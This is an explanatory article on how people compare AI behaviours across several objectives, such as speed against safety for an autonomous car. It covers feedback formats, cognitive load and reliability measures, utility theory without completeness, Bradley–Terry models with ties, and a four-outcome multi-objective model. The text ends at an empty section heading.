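# Cognitive load in eliciting preferences over several objectives: how much feedback formats can express and what people can reliably judge

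## Comparison formats and the effort of judging several objectives

Developers of AI systems often cannot write a numerical rule for good behaviour, so they ask people to compare examples of behaviour instead. Suppose a person watches recordings of two drives by an autonomous car over the same route. Drive A takes 14 minutes and passes a cyclist half a metre away, while drive B takes 18 minutes and passes a metre and a half away. The person says which drive is better. A program fits a score to thousands of these answers, and the car then learns by trial and error to drive in ways that score highly. Researchers call this method preference-based reinforcement learning, though for chatbots they usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

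In this pair, A is faster and B is safer. If the person answers only "B", the program can't learn that safety decided the matter or that the person hesitated. The developer could, for example, ask for separate verdicts on speed and safety, or let the person decline to rank A and B. Such answers carry more information, but people may find them harder to give or may give them less consistently. Working out how much of the extra information survives requires both theory and evidence about people, and both need some vocabulary.

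### Speed against safety

An *objective* is one respect in which people judge behaviour, and *d* is the number of objectives, here two. Suppose A earns 8 out of 10 for speed and 4 for safety, while B earns 5 and 9. (These are invented numbers, and a real person would have trouble producing them, which matters below.)

A third drive, C, takes 18 minutes and also passes the cyclist at half a metre, so it scores 5 for speed and 4 for safety. C is easy to judge because A and B both *Pareto-dominate* it, meaning that each is at least as good as C on every objective and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates, so here it consists of A and B. Researchers apply the same term to policies, the rules by which the car picks its actions.

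"They're equally good" and "I can't rank them" sound alike but mean different things. *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi's master's thesis from Politecnico di Milano, starts from the relation "at least as good as". Two options are equivalent if the relation holds in both directions, and a person who sees them that way is *indifferent*. They are *incomparable* if it holds in neither direction. A person would be indifferent between B and a second drive with the same time and gap, whereas A and B are incomparable when judged objective by objective. A small improvement separates the two cases. Cutting ten seconds from one of two equally good drives makes it the better one, but cutting ten seconds from A still leaves it less safe than B, so the pair stays incomparable.

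People also decline to rank a pair when they haven't seen enough. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier decision theorists in distinguishing conflict between objectives from missing data, ambiguous requests and the person's own irrationality. A person will answer "can't say" when a camera misses the cyclist, just as they would when facing a real dilemma, and the developer can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

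Many people would simply choose B over A. One way to describe their preferences is with *objective weights*, numbers that set how much each objective counts toward a single score. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and B scores 7. With a weight of 0.8 on speed, A wins by 7.2 to 5.8. The two drives tie at 6.5 when the speed weight is 0.625, and A wins at any higher speed weight. A person with fixed weights always has an overall answer, though it is sometimes "equal". Whether people have such weights is disputed, and Drago and colleagues build on a theory in which a clear preference arises only when one option dominates.

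The usual bridge from scores to answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula of 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one option:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(s_B) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

With equal weights the difference is 7 − 6 = 1, and the probability of choosing B is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They computed each score by adding up predicted reward over a short clip, and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.73 to 0.71. The formula combines each drive's speed and safety into a single score, so an overall verdict gives less information about any one objective as d grows.

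### From forced choice to free text

A *feedback format* is the set of answers a person may give. The table lists eight formats, ordered roughly by what a person must provide, with an example answer about the drives for each.

| Format | An answer about the drives | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "B" | 2 |
| Choice with a tie | "Equally good" | 3 |
| Four-outcome comparison | "Neither is better, and they aren't equal" | 4 |
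| Graded strength, five points | "B is slightly better" | 5 |
| Ranking of A, B and C | "B, then A, then C" | 6 |
| One verdict per objective | "A on speed, B on safety" | 9, with ties allowed on each |
| Preference under stated weights | "If safety counts for 80%, B" | 2 for each set of weights |
| Free text | "I'd take A if it had waited to pass the cyclist" | no limit |

Many experiments stop at the second row. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, defines a comparison as better, worse or equal. A person who finds A and B incomparable then has to misreport this as a tie or pick a winner. The four-outcome comparison adds "incomparable" as an answer, but learning from it requires a model other than Bradley–Terry.

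Graded scales also record how strongly someone prefers one response to another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants chose among five points from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The midpoint is optional. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some early work on language models used eight points, and that an even number rules out ties. Neither scale has a point for incomparable responses such as A and B. The nearest option, "about the same", would wrongly describe them as roughly equal.

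A single ranking of four drives gives six pairwise comparisons, but the person has to keep all four in mind and decide whether A goes above or below B, even when each is better on a different objective. Judging each objective separately avoids that trade-off. Drago and colleagues cite chatbot training in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. This format takes d questions, one per objective, instead of a single question, and the developer still needs a way to set the weights.

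Stating the weights in the question solves that last problem. Drago and colleagues think this format is demanding, even though having only two possible answers makes it look like one of the least demanding in the table, because the person must put quantities on the objectives and then combine them. They offer this as an opinion, not a measurement. It is plausible for the drives, because someone watching the recording has to come up with a score such as "4 for safety" themselves.

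Free text lets people say almost anything, including what would have changed their verdict. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and put descriptions and demonstrations among the kinds of feedback that demand the most concentration. A person or program must also translate the text into a form that a reward model can learn from, which can introduce errors.

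### Measuring load and reliability

*Cognitive load* is the mental effort that a judgement demands. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at the NASA Ames Research Center. It divides workload into mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration (*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, 2025). Nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, used it (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026).

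*Just Like This* (2026), a study of graphics interfaces, uses the procedure that is common today. People rate each component on a slider from 0 to 100, and researchers call the plain mean of the six ratings the raw score. Someone who has spent an hour on driving clips might answer 70, 5, 40, 60, 35 and 30, for a raw score of 40. (Performance runs from perfect to failed, so a higher number means a heavier load on every component.) In the original version, each person also compares the six components in pairs, 15 comparisons in all, to set personal weights for them. Many researchers now skip this step, which is itself a task of weighting several objectives.

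Comparing scores across studies takes care because the scales differ. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 20, while *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long answers to clinical questions, adapted the items to a seven-point scale. People also fill in the questionnaire after the task, so a high score reflects the whole session and doesn't identify which pairs were hard to compare.

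Response time can be used as a measure for individual pairs. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds on an average query, with clips of one to two seconds. For all but the shortest clips, response time grew roughly in line with clip length, so a fair test of two formats has to use the same clips. Even then, response time is hard to interpret, because a slow answer may reflect difficulty or care, and a fast one can come from an easy pair or from a person who has stopped looking.

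Dropout, the share of people who quit before the end, has a similar problem. Metz and colleagues list retention as a sign of how expressive a format feels, because people may quit when they can't say what they mean, not only when they are tired. Those who stay are the ones who coped, so their consistency makes the format look better than it is. Exclusions can have the same effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, dropped 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

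*Reliability* is how far a person's answers repeat on retest and fit with their other answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten participants after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where the original answer had been "slightly better", they preferred the same response in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which is too small a sample to show whether their answers were more consistent than chance. The paper used only the "much better" judgements to test its models, so these grades of preference were useful mainly as a guide to which answers to trust.

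Large datasets rarely repeat an item exactly, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for pairs of very similar items scored by the same annotator in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. It counts a gap of 15 points or more between the two scores as inconsistent. Because the items are not identical, some of those gaps may reflect real differences in the annotator's opinion of them.

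Consistent answers should be *transitive*, so a person who prefers B to A, and A to some drive D, should also prefer B to D. In forced choices, a violation appears as a cycle. Three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so the baseline rate from pure guessing is a quarter of all triples. Formats with ties need more caution. Let A* be drive A with ten seconds cut. A person who finds B incomparable to both A and A*, but has only a tie button to express this, will say that A ties with B, that B ties with A*, and that A* beats A. These answers look incoherent even though the person judged all three pairs sensibly, because the format has no separate option for incomparability.

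### Why effort and reliability can move apart

Metz and colleagues distinguish how tiring a format is from how reliable its answers are. They propose measuring "ease" with surveys and response times, and "precision" with repeated queries. They expect formats with fewer possible answers to get more consistent ones, because the options are more distinct, but this is a hypothesis from their reading of the literature.

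Annotators can prefer a format that takes more effort if it lets them judge more closely. In *CQA-Eval*, one annotator found marking an answer sentence by sentence more mentally demanding than judging it as a whole, but still preferred it, saying that it allowed better annotation. Another found single sentences tricky to judge out of context. These are the impressions of only two people.

Low effort can also produce consistent answers. A person who always picks the faster drive, ignoring the cyclist, can answer each comparison in a second, repeat every answer on retest and never form a cycle of preferences. Retests and transitivity checks measure whether a person applies the same standard throughout, so they don't detect when that standard leaves out an objective.

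Christiano and colleagues gave raters an order of priority for three of the eight simulated robots. For the four-legged "Ant", standing upright came first, and speed to the right mattered only as a tiebreaker. A rule like "leave cyclists a metre, then compare times" would settle A against B quickly, because the developer has already made the trade-off and the rater only applies it. So the 3 to 5 seconds raters took per answer are weak evidence about how hard people find it to weigh objectives for themselves.

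### Ties and incomparable pairs in training data

The same contractors could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell" by pressing one of four arrow keys, so the richer format took almost no extra physical effort. The program assigned the whole label to the winner when the choice was clear, split it equally between the two clips for a tie, and left "can't tell" answers out of the database.

Splitting a tie has a definite effect on the scores. The program minimises the loss

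−μ_A log P(A preferred) − μ_B log P(B preferred)

where μ_A and μ_B are the shares of the label, 0.5 each for a tie. If the model currently gives B a probability of 0.73, a tie costs 0.81. The cost falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are one half, that is, when the two scores are equal. For two equally good drives this is what the developer wants. But suppose a person pressed "tie" over A and B because the choice seemed impossible. In a weighted score, the program would learn that three extra points of speed exactly make up for five lost points of safety, the speed weight of 0.625 from before. The person never said that.

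Throwing out "can't tell" had a reasonable motive here. The instructions reserved it for clips that a contractor didn't understand or found hard to evaluate, such as a pendulum off the side of the screen, and the Atari contractors were to use it as little as possible. Yet the button would also have caught any conflict that the priority rules did not settle. Drago and colleagues object that practical systems still do not separate the two cases, and Bianconi describes incomparable answers as simply discarded in the training of language models too. (Bianconi is also an author of the paper with Drago, so these are not independent witnesses.)

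Simulated annotators follow the same pattern. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built on simulated teachers with various irrationalities, and *RIME* (2024) gives the rules for such teachers. One teacher returns an even split when the total rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold. Another skips the query when both clips earn very little reward. Neither rule can represent conflict between objectives, because each clip has only one true reward.

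Work on language models often discards even ties. Direct preference optimization trains a model directly on pairs of a winning and a losing answer, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes discarding pairs without a clear winner as a common approach. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds that earlier preference datasets contain no ties. It argues that if people see some pairs as equal, a reward model trained on such data will misestimate how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

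When people answer "can't tell" because objectives conflict, discarding those answers also removes the pairs in which one drive is faster and the other is safer. With the three drives, the program would keep the easy comparisons, A over C and B over C, but lose the comparison of A with B.

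## Theory: what indifference and incomparability labels can represent

A program can learn from the answer "incomparable" only if its model of the person can represent that answer. The Bradley–Terry model cannot, because it gives each drive a single score, and two scores are either equal or one is larger. Economists have argued since the 1940s about the underlying assumption that a person always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

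### The completeness axiom

The notation x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". The *completeness axiom* requires that, for any two options x and y, a person accepts x ≽ y, y ≽ x, or both. It therefore allows indifference, where the person accepts both, but rules out incomparability, where they accept neither. If the person's preferences are also transitive, they can place any finite set of options in a single ranking, with ties where needed. Numbering the ranks then gives each option one score, and these scores represent all of the person's preferences among those options.

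Drago and colleagues point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms founded modern utility theory, had doubts about completeness. Aumann (1962) considered it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and developed a theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. People violate the other axioms too, but someone who notices that their preferences run in a circle will usually agree that something is wrong. Someone who can't rank drive A against drive B hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. On Drago and colleagues' reading, forcing such a person to decide violates their rationality.

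The best-known defence of completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences can leave them worse off. A person who can't rank drive B against either drive A or A*, the version of A that is ten seconds faster, might swap A* for B and later swap B for A, ending up with a drive they consider worse than the one they started with. But they can avoid this by remembering that they gave up A* and refusing anything worse than it. So the argument shows that people with incomplete preferences need to keep track of their earlier choices, not that they must be able to rank every pair.

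### Several utilities that must agree

One score can respect every preference a person has and still claim too much. Scores of 6 for A, 7 for B and 4.5 for C correctly put A and B above C, but they also put B above A, which the person may never have said. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, replaces the single score with a list of scores, u₁ to u_d, and the rule

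x ≽ y exactly when uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every i

All four answers follow from this rule. With speed as u₁ and safety as u₂, one option is better if it Pareto-dominates the other. The person is indifferent if the options score equally on both objectives, and the options are incomparable if one scores higher on speed and the other scores higher on safety.

According to *Partial representations of orderings* (2024), every relation that is transitive and counts each option as at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of utilities. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that even representations with continuous utilities need surprisingly weak conditions, except when the set of utilities must be finite. Aumann's 1964 correction, published under the original title, reported that one of his 1962 theorems was false as stated but held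 when a finite number of linear functions defined the preferences. For a finite collection of clips, finitely many utilities always suffice, so these difficulties matter only when someone extends the theory to all possible drives.

A car's policy produces different drives in different traffic, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries over drives. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok extended the rule to lotteries in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. One lottery is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility in the set. They assumed only the standard axioms other than completeness, plus a technical condition on the set of prizes.

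The utilities in these theorems can be different weightings of the objectives rather than the objectives themselves. Suppose a person thinks speed deserves a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.3, drive A scores 5.2 and B scores 7.8, and at 0.5 they score 6 and 7. B scores higher at both ends and therefore everywhere between, so this person prefers B, although A is faster. If the range is 0.5 to 0.8 instead, B scores higher at 0.5 and A at 0.8, so the drives are incomparable. The utilities that must agree for one drive to be preferred are then two ways of weighing speed against safety, and a developer would be wrong to label them "speed" and "safety".

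Small differences cause a different problem, because they can make indifference intransitive. Suppose someone can't notice a difference of five seconds but can notice ten. They will call a drive of 14:00 equal to one of 14:05, and 14:05 equal to 14:10, but prefer 14:00 to 14:10. *Partial representations of orderings* classes such preferences, called *semiorders*, among those that no set of utilities can represent under Ok's rule. They are common, since anyone who judges clips by eye has some threshold of this kind.

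### Separating indifference from indecision

Someone who can't rank A and B may still have to choose one of them. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that we can therefore infer from a choice of A over B that the person considers A at least as good only if their preferences are complete.

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) showed that an observer can still tell indifference from indecisiveness by comparing a person's choices from different menus. The standard rule of consistency is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose a person is willing to take either A or B when only those two are on offer, and is willing to take B from a larger menu that also contains A. The axiom then requires them to be willing to take A from the larger menu too.

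When A* is added to the menu, a person who is indifferent between A and B drops both, while an undecided person drops A but may still take B. Taking B violates the axiom, because B has stayed acceptable while A hasn't. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice on a weaker version of the axiom, under which this behaviour is a sign of indecision and not a mistake.

This method is laborious for a developer because it requires a well-chosen A* for each pair and repeated choices from several menus. The choices must be repeated because a single choice can't show that a person would have accepted either option. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes the task as challenging even in an experiment designed for it. An "incomparable" button would get the same information from one answer, but only if people use "incomparable" in the theory's sense.

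Analysts of multi-criteria decisions have worked with incomparability for decades. Bernard Roy's ELECTRE methods test whether one option *outranks* another. Usually, the criteria on which the first option is at least as good must carry enough of the total weight, and the first option must not be so much worse on any other criterion that it triggers a veto. Suppose A is faster, B is safer, speed and safety each carry half the weight, and the required share is 60%. Neither option outranks the other, so the method reports them as incomparable. If safety carries 80% of the weight, B meets the weight requirement, but a veto for losing more than two points of speed would still block it. In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough extra safety always makes up for lost speed. Outranking also departs from Ok's rule, because A can outrank B, and B outrank D, without A outranking D.

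### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

These theories describe what a person prefers, but real answers are noisy, so a program needs probabilities. Statisticians added ties to the Bradley–Terry model first. In the formulas below, δ is the score of A minus the score of B.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge has a threshold of perception, η, and reports a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds it:

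P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − η)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + η))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

When η is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns. Roger Davidson's version of 1970 instead gives the tie a score of its own, ν, which competes with the two preferences:

P(A preferred) = exp(δ/2) / D

P(B preferred) = exp(−δ/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D, where D = exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν

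In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is ν times the geometric mean of the two options' win probabilities, so ties are most common between equally good options. Davidson's model with ν = 2.72 and Rao and Kupper's with η = 1.31 both predict ties for 58% of pairs with equal scores. But at a score difference of δ = 3, Davidson's predicts 37% ties and Rao and Kupper's 14%, so the same labels can lead to different scores under the two models.

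Using either model is better than discarding ties. Drago and colleagues report that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* added both to language model training, which allowed tied pairs to be included without the performance loss they cause in the standard method. But both formulas depend only on δ, which is zero both for a pair of identical drives and for a pair in which speed and safety exactly cancel. Each model therefore predicts the same answers for the two pairs, and representing an "incomparable" label requires a model that represents the objectives separately.

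### A model with four outcomes

Drago and colleagues propose such a model, called multi-objective Bradley–Terry (MOBT). It replaces the single number δ with a list of differences, one for each objective. A scores 8 and 4 points and B scores 5 and 9, so the list is (3, −5).

They begin with what any sensible model should predict in extreme cases:

- If the first option is far better on every objective, "first better" should be the most likely answer, and if it is far worse on every objective, "second better" should be.
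- If the options are equal on every objective, "indifferent" should be the most likely.
- If the first option is far better on some objectives and worse by the same amount on the rest, "incomparable" should be the most likely.

These conditions govern only the most likely answer, so they leave room for mistakes. MOBT meets them by giving each answer a score h and turning the scores into probabilities, as Bradley–Terry does:

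P(answer) = exp(h of that answer) / sum of exp(h) over all four answers

h(first better) = (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

h(second better) = −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

h(indifferent) = α

h(incomparable) = γ × √d × SD(δ₁, …, δ_d) + β

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary across objectives. α and β set how readily the person answers "indifferent" and "incomparable", respectively, in general, and γ sets how strongly conflict between objectives pushes them toward "incomparable". With two objectives, the score for "incomparable" simplifies to γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β.

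Take α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. For differences of (3, −3), the two preference scores are 0, the indifference score is 1, and the incomparability score is 0.5 × 6 / √2 = 2.12. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72 and 8.34, which add up to 13.06, so the probability of "incomparable" is 8.34 / 13.06, or 64%. The table gives this pair and four others, with the chance that the first option wins a forced choice based on the same total difference.

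| Differences (speed, safety) | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable | First wins forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% | 50% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% | 50% |
| (3, 3) | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% | over 99% |
| A against B: (3, −5) | 2% | 12% | 12% | 74% | 12% |
| A against C: (3, 0) | 43% | 2% | 26% | 28% | 95% |

Forced choice gives 50% in both of the first two rows. However many people answered, the developer couldn't tell a painful dilemma from two identical drives, whereas the four-outcome answers differ sharply. (B's 88% chance of beating A in a forced choice is higher than the 73% in the earlier example because MOBT adds the objectives together, while the earlier score averaged them.)

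The model includes Davidson's model and the Bradley–Terry model as special cases. With only one objective, there can be no disagreement between objectives. Setting β to minus infinity then removes the "incomparable" answer and gives Davidson's model with ν = exp(α). Setting α to minus infinity as well removes the "indifferent" answer and gives the original Bradley–Terry model.

MOBT doesn't enforce strict Pareto dominance, although the theory behind it does. Suppose one drive is much faster and the other is ahead on safety by k times as much. With γ = 0.5, the formula makes "incomparable" the most likely answer for large gaps only when k is below about 5.8. Above that, the safer drive is the most likely choice. This seems realistic, because few people would call two drives incomparable if one was a minute faster and the other prevented a death. Raising γ raises the limit on k. At γ = 0.71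 the limit disappears, and "incomparable" is the most likely answer for any large conflict.

When γ is above 0.71, the model makes another error by rating "incomparable" as a likelier answer than "A" when comparing A with C. This should never happen, because A dominates C, being three points faster and equally safe. In the table, "incomparable" has a probability of 28% and "A" has 43%, but with γ = 1 these would be 53% and 28%. The error arises because the standard deviation measures how much the differences between A and C vary across objectives, even when no objective favours C.

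With four objectives, no value of γ gives sensible labels in every case. If one drive is far better on three objectives and worse by the same amount on the fourth, the limit conditions require "incomparable", which needs a γ above 0.577. But if one drive is better on a single objective and equal on the other three, "first better" should beat "incomparable", which needs a γ below 0.577. Drago and colleagues show that a γ can meet both requirements only when there are two or three objectives. They also prove that, even with unlimited answers, the labels leave the separate objectives partly undetermined.

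### Why the loss cannot be convex

To fit the scores, a program again minimises a loss, which for a single answer is −log of the probability that the model gave it. A *convex* loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point wherever it starts. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score difference. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no four-outcome model can have a convex loss and also meet the limit conditions.

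The figures in the table show that MOBT's loss for an "incomparable" label is not convex. The loss is −log 0.64 = 0.45 at (3, −3) and, by symmetry, at (−3, 3). At the midpoint, (0, 0), it is −log 0.175 = 1.74. A convex function's value at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends, which here is 0.45.

The general proof extends this to every model. Suppose all four losses are convex. Along the line (x, −x), conflict grows in both directions from zero.

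1. At both far ends, "incomparable" must be the most likely of four answers, so its probability stays above one quarter and its loss levels off at a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so the probability of "incomparable" is the same number p all along the line.
2. At zero, "indifferent" must be more likely than "incomparable", so its probability there exceeds p, and p must be below one half.
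3. If the probability of "indifferent" stayed above zero at a far end, convexity would make it at least as high there as at zero, and it would beat "incomparable" where it is supposed to lose. So it must fall to zero at both ends.
4. The two preferences then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither can exceed p, so each keeps more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their losses therefore level off too, and their probabilities are also constant.
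5. With three of the probabilities constant, the fourth must be constant as well. "Indifferent" therefore has a probability of zero everywhere, including at zero difference, where it was supposed to be the most likely answer.

The hill arises because the program can infer from the answer "incomparable" that speed and safety rank the two drives in opposite orders, but not which drive is faster. Either the first drive is faster and the second safer, or the reverse, and both readings fit a single pair equally well. Across thousands of pairs that share features, the program may settle on one reading for some pairs and the opposite reading for others, and get stuck at a solution that small adjustments can't improve.

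Drago and colleagues put an upper limit on the resulting error in the predicted answers, though the actual error may be smaller. One part of the limit halves each time the number of answers quadruples. The other part is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", and more data don't reduce it. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the true minimum by solving a series of convex problems, but they leave an efficient method for three or more as an open question.

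This result matters most for simpler models, because it removes a guarantee they had under forced choice. Deep reward models, such as the one Christiano and colleagues trained, have a loss that isn't convex in the network's parameters even under forced choice, and developers train them anyway. Collecting separate judgments on each objective would keep the guarantee for simpler models, since each objective could have its own Bradley–Terry model.

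### How many objectives a set of labels needs

MOBT requires the developer to fix the number of objectives in advance. They might instead try to infer it from the labels by finding the smallest number that reproduces every answer. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, identify that number with the *order dimension* from mathematics. This is the smallest number of complete rankings needed so that one option is better than another exactly when every ranking places it higher. For A, B and C, it is two, because the rankings "A, B, C" and "B, A, C" both place A and B above C but order A and B differently.

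It can take three rankings to represent which of six drives are incomparable. Suppose that drive G₁ is excellent on everything but speed, G₂ on everything but safety, and G₃ on everything but comfort. Drive P₁ is poor on everything but speed, where it slightly beats G₁. Likewise, P₂ is poor on everything but safety, where it slightly beats G₂, and P₃ is poor on everything but comfort, where it slightly beats G₃. Then P₁ and G₁ are incomparable, but G₂ and G₃ both dominate P₁, and the same holds for P₂ and P₃ with the numbers changed. To show that P₁ and G₁ are incomparable, at least one ranking must put P₁ above G₁, and likewise for the other two pairs. No ranking can do this for two pairs at once. For the first two pairs, it would have to put P₁ above G₁, G₁ above P₂, P₂ above G₂ and G₂ above P₁, which is circular, so each pair needs its own ranking.

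Finding the minimum number of objectives is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Checking whether two objectives are enough is quick, but checking whether three are enough is already hard. Under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method can even guarantee an answer within a reasonable factor of the true minimum for every set of options.

The 2025 paper by Drago and colleagues offers a fast substitute that uses one ranking for each option in the largest group of mutually incomparable options. This always reproduces the labels, but it can use far too many objectives. For example, if each of ten drives is a little faster and a little less safe than the last, all ten are incomparable, so the method uses ten objectives when speed and safety would be enough.

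These are worst-case results, and real preferences may be easier to handle. Labeling errors are probably a bigger obstacle in practice, since one careless label can change the minimum number of objectives, and the theorem assumes that the labels form a consistent order. Even the exact minimum could mislead, because people who judge by speed, safety and comfort may give answers that two objectives can reproduce. Drago and colleagues (2026) treat d as known because they think the engineer must know which criteria matter to explain the task. They suggest that anyone who doesn't know d could choose the value that best predicts answers not used in training.

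### Conflict or missing information

MOBT assumes that conflicting objectives cause every "incomparable" answer, and everything it learns from those answers depends on that assumption. Drago and colleagues take the distinction between conflict and missing information from a 1995 paper by Alexis Tsoukias and Philippe Vincke, but model only conflict.

If the assumption fails, the program learns conflicts that don't exist. Suppose some recordings are dark, and people answer "incomparable" whenever either clip is too dark to judge. The formula can make that answer likely for those pairs only by making δ₁ and δ₂ disagree, so the program will infer that darkness improves one objective and harms the other. The parameter β accounts for some "incomparable" answers that aren't caused by conflict, but it applies equally to every pair, so it can't correct for a cause that affects only pairs with a dark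 clip.

The same mathematics can represent indecision caused by missing information and indecision caused by conflicting objectives. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecision in beliefs from indecision in tastes. Suppose one person knows how much safety is worth but not whether passing a cyclist at half a metre causes a crash once in ten thousand passes or once in a million. Another knows the risk but not how much it should count. The first compares the drives under each possible risk, the second under each possible utility, and each states a preference only when all the comparisons agree. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) adds that a person can have both kinds of indecision at once. A program that fits two utilities to the first person's answers would misrepresent two competing estimates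 of the crash risk as two objectives.

Pairs such as A and C offer a partial check. C is no better than A in any respect, so an "incomparable" answer can't come from conflict. A developer could mix such pairs in with the others and count how often people still call them incomparable. The developer would need to know beforehand that one drive dominates, and the count may understate the problem, because people probably need less information to judge an easy pair than a hard one.

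A more direct test, based on the distinction between beliefs and tastes, is to tell the person the crash risk of both drives and ask again. Someone who can now rank the drives was missing a fact, while someone who still can't is facing a conflict between speed and safety. The test adds a second question for every pair someone calls incomparable, and the developer has to know both risks.

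## Theory: why an overall verdict says less about each objective as objectives multiply

Even when a person knows the crash risk, their answer may not show which objectives decided it. Suppose someone compares two drives on speed, safety and comfort and answers "the first". They may have picked it because it was faster, despite a rougher ride, or because it was safer and smoother, despite taking longer. *Credit-assignment ambiguity* is uncertainty about which objectives produced an overall verdict. Simple counting shows how fast it grows as objectives are added.

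### Counting what an answer rules out

If we ignore exact ties, the first drive is either better or worse than the second on each objective. Two objectives allow four patterns (better on both, worse on both, and two mixed), and d objectives allow 2^d. If every objective has a positive weight but the developer doesn't know the weights, the answer "the first is better" rules out only the pattern in which the first drive is worse on everything. In every other pattern, the first drive is better on at least one objective, and a large enough weight on that objective would explain the answer. The answer therefore leaves three of four patterns possible with two objectives, seven of eight with three, and 1,023 of 1,024 with ten.

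The remaining patterns aren't equally likely, so a verdict still shifts the odds. Suppose the differences on the objectives are independent, follow the same bell curve centered on zero and count equally. Before the person answers, the chance that the first drive is faster is 50%. If the person prefers the first drive, that chance rises to 75% with two objectives, 70% with three, 65% with five and 60% with ten.

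Asking more questions improves the estimate of the total score but doesn't show how much each objective contributes to it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, differences of 3 and −5 on two objectives give the same probability of each answer as differences of −1 and −1, because both pairs sum to −2.

If a person presses an "incomparable" button unless one drive is better on every objective, any preference they state shows which drive is better on each objective. But such preferences become rare as the number of objectives grows. If each objective is equally likely to favour either drive, independently of the others, the share of incomparable pairs with d objectives is 1 − 2^(1−d). The table shows this share and the average information per answer, in bits. (One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.) The last two columns repeat the calculation for normally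 distributed differences with a correlation of 0.5 between every two objectives. All of these figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

| Objectives | Patterns left after a forced choice | Incomparable, independent objectives | Bits per answer | Incomparable, correlation 0.5 | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 1.5 | 33% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 75% | 1.06 | 50% | 1.5 |
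| 5 | 31 of 32 | 94% | 0.40 | 67% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1,023 of 1,024 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 82% | 0.87 |

With ten independent objectives, a person would give a clear preference in one of every 512 comparisons on average and answer "incomparable" in the rest. Each "incomparable" answer rules out only 2 of the 1,024 patterns. A forced choice between evenly matched drives gives one bit however many objectives there are, if the person answers without error. By this measure, the format that allows "incomparable" gives less information than a forced choice when there are four or more independent objectives, although the forced choice only gives information about the total.

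The table shows that a moderate positive correlation between objectives keeps the label useful as more objectives are added. Such a correlation is plausible, since a careful driver may be both safer and smoother. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If speed and safety had a correlation of −0.5, people would call 67% of pairs incomparable even with only two objectives. Training may make correlations more negative, because the car's drives get closer to the Pareto front as it improves. But people overlook trivial disadvantages, so they would call fewer pairs incomparable than strict dominance implies.

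### What the four answers can recover

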